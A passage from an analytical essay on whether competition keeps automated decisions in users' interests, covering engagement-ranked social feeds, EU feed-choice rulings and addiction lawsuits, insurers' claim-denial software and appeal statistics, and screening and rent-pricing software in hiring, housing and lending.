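This reaches the required 56% when only 29% of all insurers are careful, so the badge roughly halves the share of careful insurers needed for them to survive. But the badge makes no difference if every careless insurer can get it. A badge that required only a doctor's signature on each refusal would have this weakness, because insurers whose doctors sign in bulk would also qualify. A useful badge would have to certify something harder to imitate, such as how long reviewers spend on each file and how often they overrule the software.

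## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems offer the longest market test of these arguments. Software has chosen what people see first on the large social media platforms for well over a decade. Several of these platforms compete, most are free, and anyone can delete an app in seconds. Unlike a patient whose employer chose her insurer, a user can leave the system that makes decisions about her. Advertisers supply most of the money, but they pay for users' attention, so a platform loses income when users leave. If the ability to leave keeps automated decisions close to what people want, it should do so here.

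### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system predicts how likely a user is to react to each post she could see, for example by liking it, commenting on it or watching it to the end. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, and shows the posts with the highest scores first. It then records what she does and uses this to improve its predictions.

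In an invented example, a like counts for 1 and a comment for 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.25 |
| An angry post about politics | 5% | 8% | 0.45 |

The angry post comes first because it is more likely to draw a comment. If likes and comments counted equally, the photo would score higher, at 0.21 to 0.13. The weights therefore determine much of what the user sees, although she probably doesn't know what they are.

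This method, *engagement ranking*, treats what people do as evidence of what they want. That is often reasonable, since someone who watches every gardening video probably likes gardening. But people also do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Refilling the bowl would be safer if the guest had eaten all the salad instead.

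### Why longer visits can be worse visits

Kleinberg and colleagues model this with a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side. She watches a series of videos. After each one, her impulsive side takes her straight to the next with probability *m*. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stay. They call the impulsive pull "moreishness".

While she is still interested, each video is worth *v* to her on average. Watching it costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video there is a probability *q* that she is still interested. Once she loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to her, but she keeps watching until the impulse fails. On average she watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos that she wants and another *m*/(1 − *m*) that she doesn't, so

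videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)

value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *mW*/(1 − *m*).

Suppose that *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so that she wants ten videos.

| Moreishness (*m*) | Videos watched | Videos she didn't want | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | She stays away |

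As the company makes its videos more moreish, it sees her use rise from 10 to 15 videos. At a moreishness of 0.9, she would expect a visit to leave her worse off, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, use always peaks at the point where a visit brings the user no net benefit.

The company can't see the problem by counting videos. If it had instead made videos that held her interest for longer, so that she wanted 15 of them, the visit would be worth 7.5 to her. The average visit would last 15 videos in both cases.

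Moreishness isn't always bad either. Suppose more gripping videos are also better, so that *v* = 1.2 + 0.4*m*. The user is best off at a moreishness of 0.5, where a visit is worth 3 to her, compared with 2 at a moreishness of zero. But a company that measures success by time spent would raise moreishness to about 0.84, where a visit is again worth nothing to her.

The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the real ones, which is disputable. People may enjoy an idle hour and later call it wasted because that sounds more respectable.

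The company in this model wants its users to be happy and lacks only the data to tell when they are. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) give a less charitable explanation, that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. The explanations have different implications for competition. A rival that charges a subscription could do better if advertising is the cause. But if the cause is misreading behaviour, that rival would make the same mistake as soon as it judged its feed by how long people stayed.

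The market argument could still hold in this model, because the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app at all. If a rival offered the same videos without the pull to keep watching, a visit would be worth 5 to her instead of 0, and she would switch. But she would first have to foresee how a visit to each app would go, and the rival's app would have to be worth using even if her friends stayed on the original one.

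### What experiments show about users' wishes

People do not seem to predict their own social media use very well. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021, *Digital Addiction*) tested this in a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. One intervention temporarily paid people to use social media less, and the other let them set limits on their future screen time.

People who could set limits on their phone use reduced it substantially. This suggests that they wanted to limit their future use, since someone who already uses her phone as much as she wants doesn't need a limit. The payments also continued to reduce use after they ended, a sign that social media is habit-forming. By fitting an economic model to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 19 minutes of every hour.

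They also found evidence that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how their habits form. This weakens exit, because a user who expects to watch 10 videos but watches 15 will overrate the app that keeps her longest. But by the same estimate, less than a third of use comes from poor self-control. The figure also depends on the economic model, and the experiment took place during a pandemic, when people had fewer other things to do.

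In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about individual posts, comparing those that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for them with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, and said that these made them feel worse about their political opponents. Across all topics, though, they slightly preferred the ranked posts.

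Engagement may be a decent guide to which jokes or sports clips people like but a poor guide to which political arguments they want to read. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the number of angry and partisan posts, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and compared them over three months with users who kept the ranked feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*. People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil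 content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on political polarisation.

The drop in time spent could mean that people like ranked feeds better, as defenders of ranking can reasonably argue, or only that the chronological feed is easier to stop scrolling. People might prefer ranking because a chronological feed gives most space to whoever posts most often, and a user may have to scroll past twenty posts from a shop to reach one from her sister. But in the example above, a user who goes from 15 videos to ten may or may not have wanted the other five. Time spent can't show which explanation is right, so the experiment supports neither side as strongly as it might seem to.

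Milli and colleagues asked people directly, which makes their results more useful here. The results suggest that most users would lose something if platforms abolished ranking, and that many would change what it rewards. Users cannot make that change if they can only choose between a ranked and a chronological feed.

### Why users stay on platforms they would rather not have

Suppose a user understands all this and wants to leave Instagram. If her friends organise their social life there, she will miss invitations and jokes if she leaves. She may therefore stay for reasons that have little to do with how good the feed is.

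Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this effect in experiments with college students, whose answers had real consequences. Economists usually value a free app by asking how much money a person would accept to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. The researchers also asked about everyone giving it up together.

People can value an app very differently depending on whether they would quit alone or with everyone else. For example, a hypothetical student wants $40 to quit alone but would pay $10 for everyone at her college, including her, to quit. The usual method, which asks about quitting alone, values the app at $40 for her, even though she would be $10 better off if nobody there used it. The $50 difference is how much worse off she would be as the only student without the app than if no student had it.

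Bursztyn and colleagues found that, by the usual method, the students benefited from both TikTok and Instagram. The result became negative once the study included the harm to people who don't use the app. An earlier version of the paper reported that large shares of active users would have preferred the platform not to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap".

Continued use is therefore poor evidence of satisfaction in such a market. A rival app that would suit every student better can also fail if it has to win them one at a time. But college students may depend on shared apps more than most adults do. The trap also doesn't depend on engagement ranking, since a student could fear missing out even if the network showed posts in chronological order. It should be weaker for products that people mostly use alone, such as chatbots, because a dissatisfied user can leave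 without coordinating with anyone.

### When users' data gives a platform its advantage

Recommender systems learn from their users, so people may be better off on a platform with many users even if they don't care where their friends are. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that compete for users and whose recommendations depend on both their software and the data that users supply. In this model, competition doesn't fully align the outcome with what is best for users, whether the platforms share their data or keep it separate.

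With separate data, users can get stuck on the worse platform. The table gives an invented example of how good the recommendations would be.

| | If everyone uses it | If one person uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A, with better software | 10 | 4 |
| Platform B, with worse software | 6 | 3 |

If everyone is on platform B, each user gets 6 points. Anyone who moves alone to platform A gets only 4, because A has no data from other people. So nobody moves, though each user would gain 4 points if they all moved together. Platform B could let its quality fall from 6 to just above 4 without losing any users.

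Sharing the data would let a lone user of platform A benefit from what everyone else had taught the software, but it can also discourage platforms from experimenting with what they show users. To learn what people like, a system must sometimes show them unfamiliar posts, many of which they won't enjoy. Suppose each user of a platform that experiments loses 1 point of enjoyment, and every user of both platforms later gains 3 points from what the system learns. The experimenting platform's users then gain 2 points overall while the rival's users gain 3, so users prefer the platform that doesn't experiment. If both platforms respond by not experimenting, everyone misses out on a gain of at least 2 points.

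This result is about the quality of recommendations, and the model doesn't include advertising, regret or users who want to set their own feeds. Real platforms can reduce the advantage of having more users by buying data or by learning quickly from a few users. A newcomer can also succeed, as TikTok did in a market that already had Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The model is still a counterexample to the general assumption that competition between platforms must lead to the feed that users would choose.

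### Who has given users control over their feeds

Competition has given users some control over what they see. Bluesky, a social network that resembles the old Twitter, lets users switch between feeds that other people have built, such as a chronological feed or one about birds. This is close to what the market argument predicts, which is that a newcomer will offer control to people whom the established platforms have disappointed.

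However, Bluesky remains far smaller than Instagram or TikTok. Perhaps most people don't care enough about choosing a feed to change networks. Or they may care but stay where their friends are, as we would expect from the collective-trap experiments. We can't tell which explanation is right from Bluesky's size alone.

Letting users choose between feeds may also help less than it seems. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning outsider who builds a tool to re-rank a user's feed would have to favour whatever engages the user, if the outsider knows only the user's past clicks. An independent feed builder would need better information to avoid this, for example from asking users what they were glad to have seen.

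Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative feed that does not rely on *profiling*, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Article 27 requires them to make the choice between feeds easy to reach, and Article 25 bans "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they didn't mean to make. Fabbri (2026) describes in *Ineffective by design* how little these rules achieved on Facebook and Instagram until a campaign group went to court.

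Both platforms already offered a feed without profiling. But according to the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025), Meta hid it behind a logo, and users who chose it lost direct access to functions such as private messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them, and sometimes when the user switched sections. Bits of Freedom says Meta does this because it earns more from a feed where it can show more advertisements based on people's interests and behaviour.

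The group sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a Dutch parliamentary election. On 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken the law by failing to preserve users' choice of feed, as Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*. The judges held that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. They ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices until the users change them, and to make the option easy to find. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* gives the penalty as €100,000 per day of non-compliance, up to €5 million.

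Meta told the court that these changes would take six to twelve months. It introduced them in about three, on 6 January 2026, although around 4% of users still had the old design in mid-March. Meta appealed the order, but withdrew all but its procedural objections the day before the hearing. On 10 March the appeal judges upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri notes that a ruling in Meta's favour could bring back the version that other Europeans still have.

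Meta gave Dutch users a lasting choice of feed only after a court ordered it to, which is fairly strong evidence that competition had not supplied that control. It is weaker evidence that users wanted the choice. If hardly anyone did, offering it would have cost Meta little advertising income, so Meta's resistance may mean that it expected a fair number of people to keep the other feed. Meta may also have resisted only because it didn't want national courts designing its apps, since it argued that the matter belonged to European regulators.

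Even those regulators have trouble finding reliable figures on how many people use such controls. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling or change their other recommendation settings. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use more control if they get it. Comparing Dutch users with Belgian or German ones could help answer that question, since only the Dutch have a choice that lasts.

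### The law on addictive design in late 2026

Courts and legislators have begun to treat engagement features as possible harms in themselves. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued them, in the first such case to reach trial (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

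Six million dollars matters little to companies of this size, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. On 26 August Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory for $17.1 billion, according to *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026), or up to $18 billion by other accounts. By the end of October Meta had also settled with two teenagers whose case was about to go to trial, leaving Snap as the only remaining defendant. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

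In the earlier formula, these cases raise *L*, the loss a firm suffers when it has to pay for a harmful decision. The losses came from lawsuits, mostly brought by states, rather than from users leaving. Meta also kept its ranked feed as the default for teenagers in the settlement. According to Open Canada's *Online Harms Should Not Be Reframed as User Choices*, teenagers will be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees to lift these limits. They will also be able to use a feed without Meta's algorithm and turn off autoplay, but they or their parents must choose these options. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

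Some American states have also legislated. In August a judge refused to block a California law on personalised feeds for minors. The judge did not accept that such feeds are free speech and described them as a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) criticises the verdicts, arguing that experts reject the science behind them and that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The experiments described above don't settle that dispute. Allcott and colleagues found that many adults use social media more than they would like, but this doesn't show that it makes teenagers ill.

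In July 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta may have breached the Digital Services Act through infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. On 17 September, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would restrict addictive design in services open to minors and require safeguards for feeds that rely on profiling, according to the National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

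The Commission proposed rules for adults on 11 November, in the Digital Fairness Act. Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026) lists four features that users could switch off, separately or all at once:

- autoplay without effective pauses;
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity;
- rewards or penalties that depend on how often someone uses the service;
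- insistent messages from a chatbot that simulates a personal relationship.

Companies could keep all four as long as they provide the switch. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for serious cross-border breaches. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), but the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on them. The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

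One clause of the draft, which bears directly on the market argument, counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law has long protected people from being tricked into buying something, and the clause makes explicit that this protection also applies when they are tricked into continuing to use a service.

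Critics of the proposal, including Domínguez de Olazábal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), object that a switch leaves the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the rest. The Social Democrats in the European Parliament want feeds without personalised recommendations to be the default, and addictive features to stay off until a user agrees to them (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*).

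Allcott and colleagues' results partly support the critics. People who are only partly aware of their self-control problems will see less reason to look for a switch, so turning these features off by default would reach many people whom an optional switch would miss. But the default would also apply to people who like their ranked feed and would have to turn it back on, and Milli and colleagues' results suggest that there are many of them. Neither rule would free the student who would pay to have everyone quit, because even with autoplay off, she would still have to be on the platform her friends use.

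## Evidence from systems that decide about people who did not choose them

A job applicant can't choose the software that an employer uses to screen her, and a tenant can't choose the company that scores her rental application, whereas a student who dislikes Instagram can delete it. In hiring, credit, insurance and renting, the deployer chooses and pays for the system, so providers compete to please the deployer, even though many of the errors harm the applicant or patient.

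Exit can still protect a person if the deployer loses her business because of an error. Suppose a lender would earn $2,000 on a loan to a reliable borrower, but its software wrongly refuses her. She borrows from a rival, and the lender loses the $2,000 even if she never complains. In the earlier formula for the value of review, *p*(*dL* − *g*) − *c*, *g* is the deployer's gain from the error, so here it is −$2,000. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a $2,000 scan keeps the money, so its *g* is +$2,000. Competition therefore gives firms a much stronger reason to avoid errors that turn away profitable customers than errors that save them a payment.

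A lender may not notice that it has lost money by refusing a good borrower, because she never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. Organizations also lose more from wrongly rejecting people when good applicants are scarce. A landlord with ten good applicants for one flat loses almost nothing by rejecting the best of them, but a landlord with a half-empty building loses rent. Likewise, a hospital short of nurses has more reason to check its hiring software than a firm with 500 applications for one clerical job.

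For competition to correct mistakes, rivals also have to make different decisions. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If five employers use systems whose errors are unrelated, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same system and it repeats its mistakes, all five will reject one in ten. No employer then loses these applicants to a competitor, so none has a reason to reconsider them.

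### Two lawsuits over refused care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to refuse care that their policies covered. The program predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others.

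UnitedHealthcare denies this. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that staff use the tool to suggest care and help families plan (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both rest on the insurer's own documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, including those on the program's goals, the savings it expected on this type of care, and whether anyone designed the program to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth does not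 have to hand over the source code and data. The court left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

No court has yet found that the program wrongly refused anyone care. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer in September and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that 90% of the refusals patients appealed were later reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. News stories and social media posts often report this figure as the program's overall error rate. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure is weak evidence about refusals that weren't appealed. The court's order cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it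 began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the company took on a new contractor along with the program, so the software may not explain all of the increase.

The same newsletter reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, UnitedHealthcare could have delegated decisions to the software even if its defence is true, because a medical director might sign every refusal while the software in practice determined how long each patient stayed.

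The case against Cigna concerns PxDx, a system that compares treatments with preset criteria. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the patients' allegation that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would come to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna called the ProPublica report behind these figures "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

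The judge dismissed all the claims against Cigna for refused benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatment. Three of the six patients also could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna gave evidence that it had not used the system on their claims and they had none to the contrary. But the judge did not dismiss a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, which is the duty to act in plan members' interests. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage the court had to assume that most of the patients' account was true, so it ruled only that such conduct would break the promise and did not decide whether Cigna had acted this way.

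Another of the six, Randall Rentsch, received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned what Cigna was doing only years later, from the ProPublica article in March 2023. By then his plan's deadline for suing over the refused benefits had passed. A disclosure that a patient can't interpret does little to help him appeal or leave.

By August 2026, the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) named only two plaintiffs, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. On 30 October, the two plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

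In both cases the insurer is in legal trouble because it promised that a doctor would decide. Another insurer could avoid this kind of claim by removing the promise from its documents, unless a statute requires a doctor to decide. California has such a statute, and the Cigna plaintiffs also rely on it.

### How often patients appeal and win

Medicare Advantage has the best figures on appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) finds that insurers refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in whole or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those. The appeal figures for 2023 were almost the same, although insurers refused a smaller share of requests (6.4%). In 2019, patients or their doctors appealed only 7.5% of refusals.

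Appeals over nursing care succeed even more often. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. It covered 19 companies with about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). Insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those.

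NaviHealth handled half of these requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. Insurers objected to the report (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*).

The inspector general's 97% comes from a count of refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuit concerns decisions to end stays early, so the figure is not proof against nH Predict. NaviHealth also refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth gave the Minnesota court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either service. By UnitedHealth's account, then, naviHealth's highest refusal rates are for services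 where it does not use the program.

Reversal rates were also high before nH Predict, which UnitedHealth says it began using in July 2019. Insurers reversed 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016, according to the American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018). The rates also differ by service. The American Hospital Association notes that a companion report by the inspector general put them at only 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Software may well have made wrongful refusals more common, but appeal figures alone can't show that it did.

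### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

A customer who wanted to punish a careless insurer would need a figure to compare insurers by, and the refusal rate seems an obvious choice. The last column below is the product of KFF's figures for requests and refusals.

| Insurer (Medicare Advantage, 2024) | Requests per enrollee | Share refused | Refusals per 100 enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
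| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth refuses three times as large a share of requests as Elevance, but the two insurers issue about the same number of refusals per member. This is because Elevance reviews many more requests and approves nearly all of them. A customer who chose Elevance for its low refusal rate would be about as likely to receive a refusal as a UnitedHealth member, and would have to seek permission more often. Neither measure shows how many refusals were wrong or what part software played in them.

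The published figures also combine plans and types of treatment, so a patient can't look up how a particular plan handles a treatment such as rehabilitation. The government began a pilot this year to collect more detailed figures and expects to extend it to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. The new figures could make exit more effective, but only for people who can choose their plan.

### What the appeals imply for the review model

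These figures allow a rough estimate of *d*, the share of uncorrected errors for which a firm ends up paying. It requires several assumptions:

- every refusal that an insurer reverses on appeal was an error, and every refusal it upholds was correct;
- a person checking refusals before they went out would have caught the same errors;
- patients appeal refusals by software as often, and as successfully, as refusals by staff;
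- an insurer pays for an error only if somebody appeals.

Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *o* the share of appeals they win, and *w* the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. Then

*d* = *ao* ÷ [*ao* + (1 − *a*)*w*].

Nobody knows *w*, because nobody checks the refusals that patients accept. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong (*w*) | *d*, all Medicare Advantage requests | *d*, nursing facility admissions |
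|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 68% |
| 20% | 34% | 51% |
| 50% | 17% | 29% |
| Same as appealed refusals | 12% | 18% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But elderly patients leaving hospital may accept a wrongful refusal because they are ill or don't know they can appeal. A value between a sixth and a half seems reasonable for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

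Review isn't profitable if the insurer's only penalty is paying for the treatment it wrongly refused. Review can benefit the insurer only if *L* exceeds *g* ÷ *d*. If *d* is 34%, each exposed error would have to cost the insurer about 2.9 times the price of the treatment. If *d* is 17%, it would have to cost almost six times the price.

The price of review makes less difference. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000, a doctor's check of a refusal costs $50, and *w* is 20%, so that about 27% of all refusals are wrong. Review saves the insurer money once an exposed error costs it about $3,450. If review were free, that threshold would still be about $2,900.

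Some of the assumptions probably make *d* too high. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a document. If that explained half the reversals, *d* in the second row would fall from 34% to 21%. Insurers may also uphold some refusals that were wrong. On the other hand, the estimate ignores lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It also counts the full price of a refused treatment as a gain, although an insurer may pay more later if the patient gets sicker.

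Appeals are far rarer in some other parts of the industry. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance that people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and customers appealed at least 262,982, or about three in every thousand. Customers lost about two thirds of those appeals. If a fifth of the unappealed refusals were wrong, *d* would be about half of one percent. But these claims are bills for treatment patients have already had, and insurers cited lack of medical necessity for only 5% of the refusals. Many of the others involve paperwork, so treating them like a refused hospital stay would be misleading.

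Class actions could change an insurer's calculation more than individual appeals do. If the Cigna plaintiffs represented 3 million people and won, Cigna might be liable for decisions that hardly anyone had appealed. This would raise *d* without each patient having to recognise the error. Insurers therefore have reason to fight hard over who belongs to the class before a court decides whether they did anything wrong.

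### Answering to people who are not customers

Unlike patients, who have a contract with their insurer, job applicants and prospective tenants usually have no contract with the company that wrote the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

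Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not apply to it because employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley's case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age-discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

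Under the agent theory, a provider answers to applicants as well as employers, which gives it a reason to look for good applicants whom its software screened out. Employers rarely learn about these errors, so a provider that answers only to employers will rarely fix them. One provider may screen people for thousands of employers, so a single correction could reach far more applicants than a change by any one employer.

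The case of Mary Louis shows how little review a decision subject can receive. Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. She had a government housing voucher that would cover much of her rent and a long record of paying on time. The management company rejected her because of a score from the provider SafeRent. When she sent a landlord's reference, the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She had no human review in the sense used earlier, because nobody at the company claimed the authority to change the decision.

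Louis and other applicants alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by giving too much weight to credit history and ignoring housing vouchers. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not show landlords a score for voucher holders unless independent experts had validated it. The settlement leaves open whether a provider owes such applicants a duty under housing law, but it shows that people who never bought a product can force a change in it. The litigation took more than two years, and Louis had meanwhile found another flat at a higher rent.

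### When rival landlords use the same software

Tenants who find a flat also depend on competition between landlords over the rent. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords, and the US Department of Justice alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that these recommendations were based partly on private data from competing landlords. The market argument depends on tenants being able to escape one landlord's bad decision by going to another, which is harder if both landlords have delegated the decision to the same system.

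Suppose a landlord has 100 flats at $2,000 a month. If only this landlord raises the rent by $100, eight tenants leave for cheaper buildings, and income falls from $200,000 to $193,200. If competing buildings use the same pricing software and follow the same recommendation, only two tenants leave, and income rises to $205,800. Shared software can make the increase profitable even if the landlords never speak to each other or intend to coordinate.

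The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that algorithmic pricing cost tenants an average of $70 a month in buildings that used the software. The figure comes from a model of rents under ordinary competition, so it depends on how well the model separates the effects of coordination from those of better pricing. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found evidence of both in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. Landlords with the software raised rents more in strong markets but cut them more in weak ones. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the extra mark-up at about $25 a month.

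RealPage denied breaking the law. In November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement that would stop its software from using current private data from a landlord's competitors to recommend rents. Landlords could still delegate their pricing to the software.

### When software treats people more fairly than staff

Human involvement doesn't always help the person a decision is about. A loan officer may quote a borrower a worse rate because of her race, or because she seems unlikely to compare offers. In an early version of a study, released in 2019, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues reported that American lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than others with the same credit risk. They also reported that this gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders using algorithms than at lenders who met borrowers face to face.

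The published version, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), is less favourable to the algorithms. It estimates that the higher rates cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year. The rate gaps were similar at online and traditional lenders for mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Online lenders had smaller gaps only for some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

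Other researchers doubt that the gap in rates measures discrimination. Borrowers can pay "points", an upfront fee, to lower their interest rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that differences in points offset the gap in rates in their data on federally insured loans. Minority borrowers faced the same menu of rates and fees as other borrowers but tended to choose higher rates and lower fees. On this evidence, mortgage prices contained less human bias for software to remove than the gap in rates suggests.

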